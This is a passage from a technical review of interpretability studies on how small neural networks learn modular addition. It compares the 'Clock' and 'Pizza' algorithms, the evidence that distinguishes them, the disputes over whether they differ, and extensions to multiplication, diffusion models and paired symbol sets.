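With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs are so close to opposite that their midpoint is only 0.027 from the centre. For those pairs, the logits from that circle are almost flat. Using several circles reduces the problem. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Numbers that differ by 26 are nearly opposite on the frequency-17 circle, but their midpoints are 0.53 from the centre on the frequency-3 circle and 0.34 on the frequency-44 circle.

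Model A also contained three weaker circles, which Zhong and colleagues call "accompanying pizzas". Each has twice the frequency of one of the main circles, so numbers that are opposite on the main circle are together on the accompanying one. Its contribution to the logits is proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

where w belongs to the main circle. For 8 + 2, the first cosine is −1, so the product is positive and highest at c = 10, the right answer. For two equal numbers the first cosine is 1, and the contribution favours the answer opposite the right one. An accompanying circle is therefore useful only as a correction. This formula explained about 97 to 98% of the variance in the logits when the researchers kept only an accompanying circle.

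Once Model A was trained, these corrections hardly mattered. The three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the three accompanying circles alone gave 16.7%. The corrections mattered slightly more early in training. In a similar network after 600 epochs, removing an accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the accompanying circles form to compensate for weaknesses in the main ones and that weight decay later prunes them.

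### Evidence that the two models differ

Zhong and colleagues compared the models with two measures. Gradient symmetricity asks whether a small change to the first input's embedding affects a logit in the same way as a small change to the second's. For a logit Q(a, b, c), it is the average cosine similarity between

∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b

over 100 random choices of a, b and c. It is 1 if the two gradients always point in the same direction.

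For a perfect Clock on one circle, the gradients point at the angles w(c − b) and w(c − a). Their similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. If a network simply adds its embeddings, the gradients are identical and their similarity is 1.

Distance irrelevance concerns the correct answer's logit. Group the input pairs by their difference d = a − b, and compare the spread within groups with the total spread:

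distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation within a group) / (standard deviation over all pairs)

A perfect Pizza scores 0, because all pairs with the same difference get the same correct logit. Pizzas typically score 0 to 0.4, and Clocks 0.4 to 1.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the first six principal components | 91.4% | 100% |

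The gradient result rules out the Clock in Model A but gives little evidence of what Model A does instead. Constant attention adds the two embeddings, apart from a skip connection that carries the second number forward again, so the design almost guarantees symmetric gradients. Model B's 33% is also well above the zero expected of a perfect Clock, possibly because its attention does only part of the multiplication, as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed.

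Distance irrelevance is better evidence for the Pizza than for the Clock. A perfect Clock gives every correct answer the same logit, which makes the ratio 0/0, so a high value in a real network describes the pattern of its imperfections. When the researchers isolated Model B's circles, its correct logits varied with a + b, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. They suspect that the final step, which scores the answers, is imperfect once the other circles are gone.

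#### One circle at a time

The most direct evidence comes from replacing a network's embeddings with their projection onto one circle. Model A then got 32.8% of all sums right. Its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

Keeping the first six principal components, which contain three circles, raised this to 91.4%. The paper doesn't explain why the result is lower than the 99.7% for the main circles without their companions. The difference may arise because the test that gave 99.7% kept the small remaining components of the embeddings.

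Zhong and colleagues also compared all of Model A's logits, for right and wrong answers, with the two formulas. On each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas share a factor, so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even if a network followed the Pizza formula perfectly. The 75% is therefore not evidence that Model A partly uses the Clock algorithm.

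### How the neurons double an angle

The recipe with absolute values shows that ReLU neurons can double an angle, but trained networks do it less neatly. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of a related network with no attention and two layers of ReLU neurons. Removing the second set of ReLUs left accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss, so they were unnecessary. Almost every neuron in the first layer served a single circle. One circle used 44 neurons, whose weights pointed in many different directions. When the researchers moved the midpoint around a circle, the neurons' combined output closely followed a wave at twice the angle.

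This confirmed that the neurons double the angle but did not explain why such an irregular collection would do so. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an integral to explain why.

Suppose a neuron's input weights point in the direction θ. If the midpoint has the direction t, the neuron's response is proportional to ReLU(cos(t − θ)), so it is active when the midpoint is within 90° of θ. Its output weights are highest for answers near the angle 2θ. Adding up such neurons over every direction gives

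∫ ReLU(cos(t − θ)) cos(wc − 2θ) dθ = (2/3) cos(wc − 2t)

where θ runs through a full turn. Since t is w(a + b)/2, the right-hand side is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), as the Pizza requires. The midpoint's distance from the centre multiplies every response equally, so it becomes the extra factor in the logits.

The ReLU is essential here. It equals (x + |x|)/2, and the x part integrates to zero, so all the doubling comes from the absolute value. The formulas for u and v crudely approximate the same integral, with neurons in only eight directions.

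A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one for each neuron. The strength of the neuron's weights gives the width, and its response multiplied by its effect on the answer gives the height. The approximation is good if the neurons' directions cover the circle fairly evenly and each output angle is twice the input angle. Both conditions held approximately in the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely. A later paper by He and colleagues derived the same angle doubling from the way training makes frequencies grow.

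#### How well the integral describes real networks

For the four frequencies in that network, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3 to 5%. Yip and colleagues also proved an upper bound on this error that can be calculated from the weights, without running the ReLU layer on every pair of inputs. The bound is 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency, which is low enough to show that the explanation captures some of what the layer does. It is about ten to twenty times the measured error because they had no efficient way to account for how errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel.

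They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks with different random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, excluding neurons whose largest component was constant. In those 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the circles. The integral therefore describes most of these networks well, but about a third contained some neurons that didn't fit the pattern.

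#### Pizza networks with Clock-like logits

Yip and colleagues then found that the Clock formula fit their main network's complete logits better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86, which the Pizza formula doesn't predict. When they kept only the contribution from the absolute-value part of the ReLUs, the Pizza formula fit better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the Clock.

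The discrepancy comes from weaker frequencies in the neurons' inputs. In about 84% of neurons across the seeds, the second-strongest frequency was twice the value of the strongest. This second frequency affects the logits in the same form as an accompanying pizza, so it helps most where the main circle is weakest.

A correction of the right size can almost hide the Pizza's dependence on a − b. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| ranges from 0 to 1, but subtracting 0.42 cos(w(a − b)) from it narrows the range to about 0.42 to 0.72. The complete logits then look much more like those of a Clock, even though the network has constant attention and its ReLU neurons still double the angle of a midpoint.

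Zhong and colleagues measured one circle at a time, which removes the correction, so the 99% they report for the Pizza formula need not conflict with this result. They also trained with a weight decay of 2, compared with 0.01 for Yip and colleagues. If weight decay prunes the accompanying circles, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, their networks should have kept less of the correction. Neither study varied the weight decay to check this.

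### From Pizza to Clock

To find out when networks use each algorithm, Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two models. They replaced each attention matrix M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones. The number α is the attention rate, which is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B. They trained many one-layer transformers with random attention rates, first at a width of 128 and then at widths from 32 to 512. (The width is the number of dimensions in an embedding, and the number of ReLU neurons was always four times as large.) They kept only the runs that reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples, which most did.

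Among networks with circular embeddings, those with low attention rates learned the Pizza algorithm and those with high rates learned the Clock. The boundary was almost a straight line on a plot of attention rate against width, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock.

Zhong and colleagues explain the boundary between the Clock and the Pizza by the relative strength of a network's attention and linear layers. The Clock needs to multiply inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only linear layers and ReLUs. Widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, but each attention head still produces only a single number to weight each input, so wider networks are more likely to learn the Pizza.

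This explanation led to a successful prediction. If the boundary keeps rising with width, a wide enough network should be able to use the Pizza even with ordinary attention (an attention rate of 1). The researchers trained transformers with this attention rate and a width of 1,024, and after several attempts they found one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. The paper doesn't report how many attempts failed. Widening the network also gave it more neurons and larger attention heads, so the sweep can't show which change moved the boundary.

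The paper describes the transition as sharp in its introduction but as continuous in its results. Zhong and colleagues suggest that networks near the boundary could be hybrids that use some circles for the Clock and others for the Pizza. A transition may also occur within a single training run. In one network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared in the logits early in training and then gradually faded.

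Zhong and colleagues still found both algorithms, and a similar transition, when they replaced ReLU with GELU, added a symbol for the equals sign, or gave the two inputs separate embeddings. How to classify individual networks is less settled. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) reports that neurons in networks with ordinary attention also respond more strongly when a is close to b on the circle, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues associate with the Pizza.

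#### Networks that keep the two inputs apart

Zhong and colleagues found that not every network without attention uses the Pizza. They trained several networks made only of embeddings, linear layers and ReLUs. Those that added the embeddings and had an extra linear layer were mostly Pizza-like. A network that concatenated the embeddings usually had a very high distance irrelevance, like a Clock, although it had no attention to multiply its inputs. Its logits on a single circle looked similar to a Clock's but not the same, and the researchers left this network for later study.

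A proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) suggests how such a network could work. It covers ReLU networks with separate weights for the two inputs, a and b. Each neuron's input weights are waves, shifted by a random angle φ₁ for a and an independent random angle φ₂ for b. Its output weights follow a wave shifted by φ₁ + φ₂. The proof shows that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

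Independent shifts remove the Pizza's weakness. Two numbers opposite each other on the circle cancel in neurons where φ₁ and φ₂ are equal, but reinforce each other in other neurons. Averaged over all the shifts, the correct logit doesn't depend on a − b, so a high distance irrelevance is not enough to show that a network multiplies its inputs through attention.

### Networks without circles

The boundary between the Clock and the Pizza describes only a minority of the networks in the sweep. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy, 34.31% had circular embeddings. Deeper networks had fewer:

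| Layers | Share with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

In the other networks, the numbers formed patterns such as a line in an unusual order or a looping three-dimensional curve. These networks also appeared at low attention rates, and including them made the boundary noisier. Zhong and colleagues didn't work out what algorithms these networks use.

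The shares probably understate how common circles are. Zhong and colleagues describe a network as non-circular if its embeddings form no circle on any plane, but their test for circularity is stricter than that description implies. It takes the first four principal components, finds the fraction of each that a single frequency explains, and averages the four fractions. A network counts as circular only if the average is at least 99.5%.

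If a network's embeddings contain two perfect circles of equal strength, principal component analysis can mix them, so each component could be half one frequency and half the other. The network would then score only about 50% and fail the test.

The looping curves may have a similar origin. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, attribute them to plots that pair components with different frequencies. Two waves plotted against each other can trace a circle if they have the same frequency, but they trace a more complicated loop if their frequencies differ. So some networks that appear non-circular could be using ordinary circles that the plots and the test failed to separate.

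Some networks learn another arrangement. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained networks on addition modulo 17 with constant attention and only two embedding dimensions, so the embeddings could be plotted in full without a projection. They formed either a circle or a grid, often an imperfect one. In a grid, many pairs with the same answer have the same embedding sum, as in the parallelograms of the 2022 effective theory. The networks with circles had the pizza slices that Zhong and colleagues describe.

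Circles became more common with stronger weight decay, rising from none to 18 in 100 runs across four strengths. Muşat suggests that weight decay keeps the neurons' biases small, which makes the boundaries between answers run outwards from the centre, like the cuts in a pizza. The network then does best if sums with the same answer line up in the same direction. In a simulation that treated the embeddings as particles, doubling the strength of this alignment raised the number of circles from 17 to 56 in 100 runs.

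The grids are less accurate than the non-circular networks in the sweep, which all reached 100%. Muşat's networks with circles averaged between 60% and 77% on held-out sums, and those without circles averaged between 18% and 52%. A two-dimensional network has no room for a second circle to correct the first, so we can't tell from these results how often a 128-dimensional network would learn a grid.

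## Whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different algorithms

Researchers who analyze one trained network usually hope to learn something about others. They are relying on the universality hypothesis, the informal idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. Zhong and colleagues reported that small changes in design or starting weights lead to "qualitatively different algorithms" for the same training set. If they are right, findings about one network may not hold for another of nearly the same design, even on a task as simple as modular addition. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues note in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that finding circuits in larger models could then be much harder than researchers expected.

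The hypothesis already had a mixed record on similar tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks learn one general method for any group, which is a set of elements with a suitable rule for combining them. Examples are the numbers on a clock, combined by addition, and the rearrangements of five objects, combined by doing one after another. The proposed method represents elements as matrices and multiplies them, and the Clock is the special case in which the matrices are rotations. The matrices a network learned, and the order in which it learned them, varied between runs. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and found a different method, based on sorting the elements into classes.

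The main challenge to Zhong and colleagues comes from two papers by a group centred on McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal. One argues that Clock and Pizza networks follow the same abstract plan, and the other argues that even the networks' first layers do the same thing.

### A shared plan for narrowing down the answer

McCracken and colleagues compare the shared plan to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which replaces one calculation with a large modulus by several with smaller ones. For example, 8 + 6 on a clock face has modulus 12, which can be split into 3 and 4. The two numbers leave remainders of 2 and 0 when divided by 3, so the answer leaves a remainder of 2 and must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. They leave remainders of 0 and 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must also be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees exactly one match whenever the smaller moduli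 have no common factor. Each list of numbers with the same remainder is called a coset.

A network can do this calculation with circles. At frequency 4, the 12 hours land on three points, one for each remainder after division by 3. At frequency 3, they land on four points, one for each remainder after division by 4. If the network adds the scores from these two circles, the right answer gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 1.

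Most grokking experiments use a prime modulus, which has no smaller factors, so no two numbers land on the same point of a frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets as runs of numbers that lie close together on that circle. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, numbers that differ by 6 land on the same point. With modulus 67, they land 1/67 of a turn apart, so 0, 6, 12 and 18 form a run of neighbours. A neuron that follows a wave of this frequency responds most strongly to the middle of the run and more weakly towards the ends.

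In the abstract algorithm, the network uses a few frequencies. For each frequency, neurons identify approximate cosets that contain the answer. The logits add up this evidence, and the highest logit belongs to the number that best fits all the frequencies.

#### Why a few frequencies are enough

On a randomly chosen circle, a given wrong answer has about a one-in-four chance of lying within 45° of the right one. The chance that it lies that close on all m circles is about 1/4^m. With modulus 113 and four circles, the expected number of such wrong answers is 113/256, or about 0.44. The number of circles needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

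McCracken and colleagues derive a more exact condition for random frequencies of equal strength. With probability at least ρ, the right answer's score exceeds every other score by more than δm if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where n is the modulus. For ρ = 0.5 and δ ≈ 0.156 this reduces to m > ln n, which is about 4.1 for n = 59 and 4.7 for n = 113. Making the modulus ten times larger adds only 2.3 frequencies. The derivation replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is never smaller and so overstates the margins. The formula is therefore better read as an estimate of how the number grows than as a strict guarantee.

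Experiments support the estimate. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with fixed and with ordinary attention on moduli from 7 to 4,013, and networks without attention on moduli up to 4,999. In every design, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve, for both prime and composite moduli.

They also changed the embedding layer by itself, a comparison missing from the studies of which circles survive training. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learned all of the frequencies, about n/2. Adding either trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer cut this to a handful. Competition for space in the embeddings therefore can't be the whole reason that networks keep so few circles, and McCracken and colleagues don't know what else is responsible.

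#### How much the shared plan explains

The definition of an approximate coset is very broad. A wave is positive on half of its circle, so the approximate coset on which a neuron is active can contain half of all the numbers. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron that follows a wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets.

First-layer neurons do follow such waves. When the researchers replaced these neurons with fitted waves in networks trained with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, accuracy usually did not fall. In the later layers of transformers, they also had to include waves in a + b.

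Their evidence on exact cosets is less clear. They first expected networks to favour frequencies that share a factor with the modulus, as the original theorem would require. But across 100,000 random seeds, networks without attention learned every frequency about equally often, both for modulus 91 (7 × 13) and for the prime 89. This led them to propose approximate cosets. For modulus 66, networks did prefer exact cosets, which they also count as strong support. Neither result tests the theory strongly if the theory is compatible with both.

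McCracken and colleagues also accept that Clock and Pizza networks differ in detail. They compare the shared plan to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections that programmers can implement with different data structures. They write that the features in their plan "can be computed by very different pizza or clock circuits", so Zhong and colleagues could still be right that the circuits differ.

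### What the first-layer neurons receive

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disagree with Zhong and colleagues about the circuits too. They model the input to a first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, as

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

where θ_a = 2πka/p is the angle of a on the circle with frequency k, and the phases φ and φ′ are shifts that can differ from neuron to neuron.

If the two phases are equal, the expression becomes

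cos φ (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θ_a + sin θ_b)

All the neurons with that frequency then depend on the same two quantities in brackets. These are the coordinates of the sum of the two points, which is twice their midpoint. Over all pairs of numbers, they fill a disc, which is the input the Pizza uses.

If the phases are independent, the neurons depend on cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b separately. Two angles that vary independently trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the cosines together and the sines together flattens the torus into the disc.

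The Clock would put the neurons' inputs on a circle, with waves of the form cos(θ_a + θ_b + φ). The model assumes that each input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. No such sum has this form, so the Clock cannot occur in the model. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. This conclusion depends on how well the model fits trained networks.

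They tested it on the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, using all the neurons with frequency 17 in Model A, the Pizza example, and all those with frequency 21 in Model B, the Clock example. Two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs in each model. Two components would also be enough for the Clock's circle, so this result alone doesn't rule out the Clock. But the points from Model B filled a disc almost identical to Model A's, while the Clock would have put them all on the rim. This is the best evidence against the original distinction, because it comes from the network that was supposed to illustrate the Clock.

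#### What the last 1% could do

The remaining 1% may still matter. If the two waves in the formula each have an amplitude of 1, a Clock-like wave with 1% of the variance would have an amplitude of about 0.14. For two numbers that are almost opposite on a circle of 59, the disc's contribution shrinks to about 0.05. The Clock-like wave would then be the larger signal for the pairs on which the Pizza is weakest.

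Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find waves of this kind in networks with ordinary attention, where some first-layer neurons combined the two separate waves with a wave in a + b of the same frequency. They describe attention as a nonlinear step too weak to give every neuron such a wave.

A small Clock-like signal could help explain an earlier result that is hard to reconcile with a pure disc. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in Model B's embeddings, its accuracy did not depend on a − b, whereas Model A failed for some values of a − b. But a signal as small as 0.14 would exceed the disc's contribution for only two of the 59 possible differences, so it may not fully explain the result.

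### Comparing hundreds of networks

To test whether the pattern held more widely, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition modulo 59. Two were transformers, one with fixed attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention; one added the embeddings and the other concatenated them. For each neuron, the researchers recorded the input pair (a, b) that activated it most strongly. If a neuron's two phases are equal, that pair has a = b.

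In the networks that added their embeddings, the neurons lay on the line a = b. With fixed attention, they spread out a little, and with ordinary attention slightly more. In the networks that concatenated their embeddings, the neurons were scattered over the whole table.

The researchers then compared the designs using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero for identical distributions. They applied it to the neurons' strongest responses and to the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had used to separate Clocks from Pizzas:

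| Designs compared | Strongest responses | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Fixed attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Ordinary attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Fixed attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |

The two kinds of transformer are very similar in where their neurons respond most strongly, but they differ clearly in gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the transformers are "very close to each other under all metrics", although they label the value of 0.775 a "very strong difference" in their table. On both older measures, the transformers are also far from the networks that simply add embeddings, which weakens the claim that all three designs are nearly the same.

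These numbers don't show that attention causes the difference. The networks with ordinary attention were trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of those with fixed attention, and either setting could affect the gradients.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that neither older measure always identifies a network's design. They calculated gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer, instead of a random sample of 100, so sampling error can't explain the overlap. They think both measures mainly detect whether the neurons' two phases differ.

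But Zhong and colleagues would expect the designs to overlap, because they had already found a wide transformer with ordinary attention that used the Pizza. If networks with ordinary attention sometimes learn the Clock and sometimes the Pizza, comparing all of them with all the fixed-attention networks will make the two algorithms look more alike than they are.

#### Counting holes

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared the shapes of the representations by counting their holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. The researchers trained 100 networks of each design at each depth from one to three layers. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the networks that added embeddings mostly had discs, while the networks that concatenated embeddings had tori. Later layers usually had discs or circles.

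The method sometimes found a disc in the logits, where the answers should form a ring. In the cases that the researchers checked by hand, it had missed a small hole in the middle. A hole count that indicates a disc is therefore weaker evidence than one that indicates a ring.

### Evidence from other groups

Other researchers have found both kinds of phase. He and colleagues' network uses the same input weights for both numbers, so the phases have to be equal. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports on a network with separate weights for the two inputs. The network's phases were independent and evenly spread, and each output phase was the sum of the two input phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that this second arrangement is enough for modular addition.

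These results support the distinction between disc and torus and suggest that a network's design largely determines which one it learns. They don't settle the disagreement about the Clock, which concerns transformers with ordinary attention.

Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, gives a case that the wave model does not describe, in which a single neuron trained on modular addition does not learn a wave of one frequency. The task alone therefore doesn't guarantee the pure waves that experiments have found in larger networks. Memana still describes the Clock and the Pizza as qualitatively different mechanisms.

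#### The same algorithm with different numbers of neurons

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) distinguish the algorithm, which is the procedure a network uses, from the circuit, which is how its neurons carry out that procedure. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 and varied the learning rule, which determines how the training error changes each weight. With standard training, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When they gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size, this number rose to about 254.

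They first fitted the Clock formula to the logits to check that the algorithm had stayed the same. They warn that a good fit is weak evidence by itself, because each formula explained 81% of the variance in artificial logits built from the other.

They therefore used two stricter tests. In the first, they added the Pizza's terms to the Clock fit. This raised the explained variance by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for artificial Pizza logits. In the second, they measured distance irrelevance, which is typically below 0.4 for a Pizza. It was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every network trained with the three learning rules they studied most closely.

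These tests rule out the Pizza in their networks, but they don't show that the networks multiply the inputs as the Clock does. The networks received the two numbers side by side. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in networks with this design, and a torus network can also have a high distance irrelevance. The Clock formula explained only 57% of the variance in the logits after standard training and 42% after equalizing the learning signals. In both cases the fitted formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly, but much of what these networks compute follows neither formula.

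### What would settle the question

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. McCracken and colleagues place the shared plan they describe at the level of the problem, although they also call it an abstract algorithm. Zhong and colleagues make a claim about the procedure, so both claims can be true.

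The Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm if two networks share an algorithm whenever they both narrow down the answer with several frequencies. A network that added correctly without using waves, or that needed far more frequencies than the logarithm of the modulus, would be a counterexample to the claim that all networks do this. Shallow networks without embeddings come close, because they use every available frequency.

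If the logits define the algorithm, networks are classified by whether the correct logit depends on a − b. Complete logits can be misleading, since Yip and colleagues found networks with fixed attention whose weaker frequencies hid most of this dependence. A better test would train many networks of both designs with the same settings, keep one circle at a time, and measure how accuracy changes with a − b. Two separate groups of results would support two algorithms, while a continuous spread would suggest that the Clock and the Pizza are the ends of a range.

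If the definition depends on what the first-layer neurons receive, an experiment could remove the waves in a + b from a transformer with ordinary attention and leave only the disc. If the network, again with a single circle, still answered correctly for numbers that are almost opposite, the multiplication in its attention would be incidental, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues believe. If it failed on those pairs, the multiplication would be essential, and the network would differ from a Pizza in the way Zhong and colleagues proposed.

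Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and group the disc and the torus together, because both are steps in the same map from a torus to a circle:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃)

But this map is just modular addition written in coordinates. Any network that starts with numbers on a circle and ends with the right answer on a circle has to reproduce it, so sharing the map is little evidence that two networks use the same procedure.

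The disc also loses information that the torus keeps, because pairs of opposite numbers all land at the centre of the disc but remain separate points on the torus. A network with a torus can therefore distinguish their sums without using other frequencies. This suggests that the clearest difference in procedure may be between networks that add their embeddings and networks that keep them separate, whether or not any trained transformer uses a pure Clock.

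## How far the findings hold outside small networks trained on addition

Modular addition differs from most of what neural networks learn because its data contain no errors, the whole problem fits in a table, and one short rule gives every answer. Researchers who treat it as a model organism expect this simplicity to make general mechanisms of learning easier to see, while a sceptic expects it to produce behaviour peculiar to the task, such as near-perfect circles and sudden jumps to 100% accuracy. *Omnigrok*'s experiments on images, film reviews and molecules didn't settle which view is right, because they relied on enlarged starting weights and small training sets. Later studies have changed the task, the kind of learner and the size of the network.

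### Multiplication as addition of exponents

Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except zero:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 (mod 7) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplying 2 by 6 corresponds to adding their exponents, 2 and 3, which gives 5. The number with exponent 5 is 5, and 2 × 6 = 12 also leaves a remainder of 5. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm.

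In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113, with the same settings Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. The model memorized its training set, 30% of the table, by about epoch 500, and its test loss dropped between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. With the numbers in their usual order, the embeddings contained every frequency at similar strength. Earlier researchers had seen the same flat pattern and concluded that multiplication needs all the frequencies.

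When Nguyen ordered the numbers by their exponents, four frequencies stood out. In that order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The pattern appeared for ten primes from 59 to 113, and for about 80% of random seeds when the prime was 113.

This removes an apparent exception to the finding that networks put numbers on circles, but multiplication is hardly a new task here. Without zero, the multiplication table modulo 113 is the addition table modulo 112 with the symbols renamed. The network receives bare symbols, and its random starting embeddings do not favour any of them, so it should learn both tables in the same way. Nguyen also does not report a test that deletes the four frequencies, or any of the measures that distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. The result supports the MIT group's claim about circular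 representations but does not bear on its claims about the weight norm.

### Drawing the answer

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used the letters A to W to stand for the numbers 0 to 22. They gave a small diffusion transformer pictures of two letters and trained it to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. They trained it on 90% of the pairs and kept a + b and b + a together in either the training set or the test set, which left about 28 unordered pairs for testing. A separate image classifier identified the letters in the model's drawings.

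When each letter had one fixed picture, the network grokked. Its attention layer carried waves of four frequencies, and the inputs to the neurons after attention consisted mainly of products such as cos(wa)sin(wb). Kim and colleagues found that, along the directions associated with each correct picture, these products combined according to the identities for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and that they explained 87 to 96% of the variance.

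This is better evidence for the Clock than most studies of addition offer, because the multiplication happens before the neurons apply their nonlinear step. It also counts against the view that trained transformers do not learn the Clock, although this network differs from the networks in that dispute in other ways besides its output.

Kim and colleagues next used 256 different handwritten pictures of each letter. The basic one-layer network no longer grokked, even when they widened it. It grokked only after they added a layer before attention, which sorted the pictures into clusters by letter, and it then reached 94% accuracy on new pairs. The result fits the MIT group's view that generalization depends on structured representations. A network trained on images has to learn which ones represent the same number before it can arrange the numbers on a circle. The usual experiments avoid this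 difficulty by giving each number its own symbol.

The network did its arithmetic early in the drawing process. Kim and colleagues replaced the partly drawn answer with a wrong letter at different points in a 50-step process. The network could correct an early replacement but never one made at step 20 or later, by which time the circular pattern in its neurons was breaking up. They didn't examine the weight norm, so their results don't show what sets the delay.

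### Two sets of symbols for the same numbers

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, asked how a language model comes to connect words in different languages. They trained each transformer on addition modulo 113 in two artificial "languages" that shared the network's internal layers but had no symbols in common, even for the numbers. They analyzed 20 networks from each of five training conditions, all of which had reached at least 98% accuracy on held-out sums.

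The network came to use much of the same mechanism for both languages. It represented their answers in nearly the same eight-dimensional part of its internal space, with an overlap of 0.94, compared with 0.21 for random subspaces. Deleting the directions it used for answers in one language almost eliminated its accuracy in the other.

Yet the network did not connect the two languages' symbols for the same number. When Riemenschneider and Frank gave it a sum in one language and read the answer in the other, it was right 1.1% of the time, barely above chance.

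Nothing in addition alone would lead the network to connect the two languages. Multiplying every number by the same k keeps every true sum true. Modulo 7, doubling turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 4 + 6 = 3. Shifting all the inputs by δ and all the answers by 2δ also preserves every sum. For modulus 113, combining these changes gives 113 × 112 = 12,656 relabelings, and the sums don't determine which of them relates the two languages.

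Adding a task that breaks the symmetry changed the result. Subtraction singles out zero, because a − a = 0 for every a. With subtraction added, zero was the only answer whose representations in the two languages pointed in nearly the same direction. Finding the larger of two numbers rules out every relabeling except the trivial one. With that task added, the average similarity between a number's two representations rose from 0.015 to 0.843, where 1 means the same direction. Even so, the network gave the right answer in the other language only 12.5% of the time.

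The same symmetry helps explain why the frequencies a network learned in the earlier experiments depended on its random starting weights. Multiplying every number by k turns a wave of frequency j into one of frequency jk, so when the modulus is prime, any nonzero frequency can be turned into any other, and the task favours none of them. This dependence on the starting weights is therefore partly a peculiarity of modular addition, and chance might play a much smaller role in a task with more kinds of relation.

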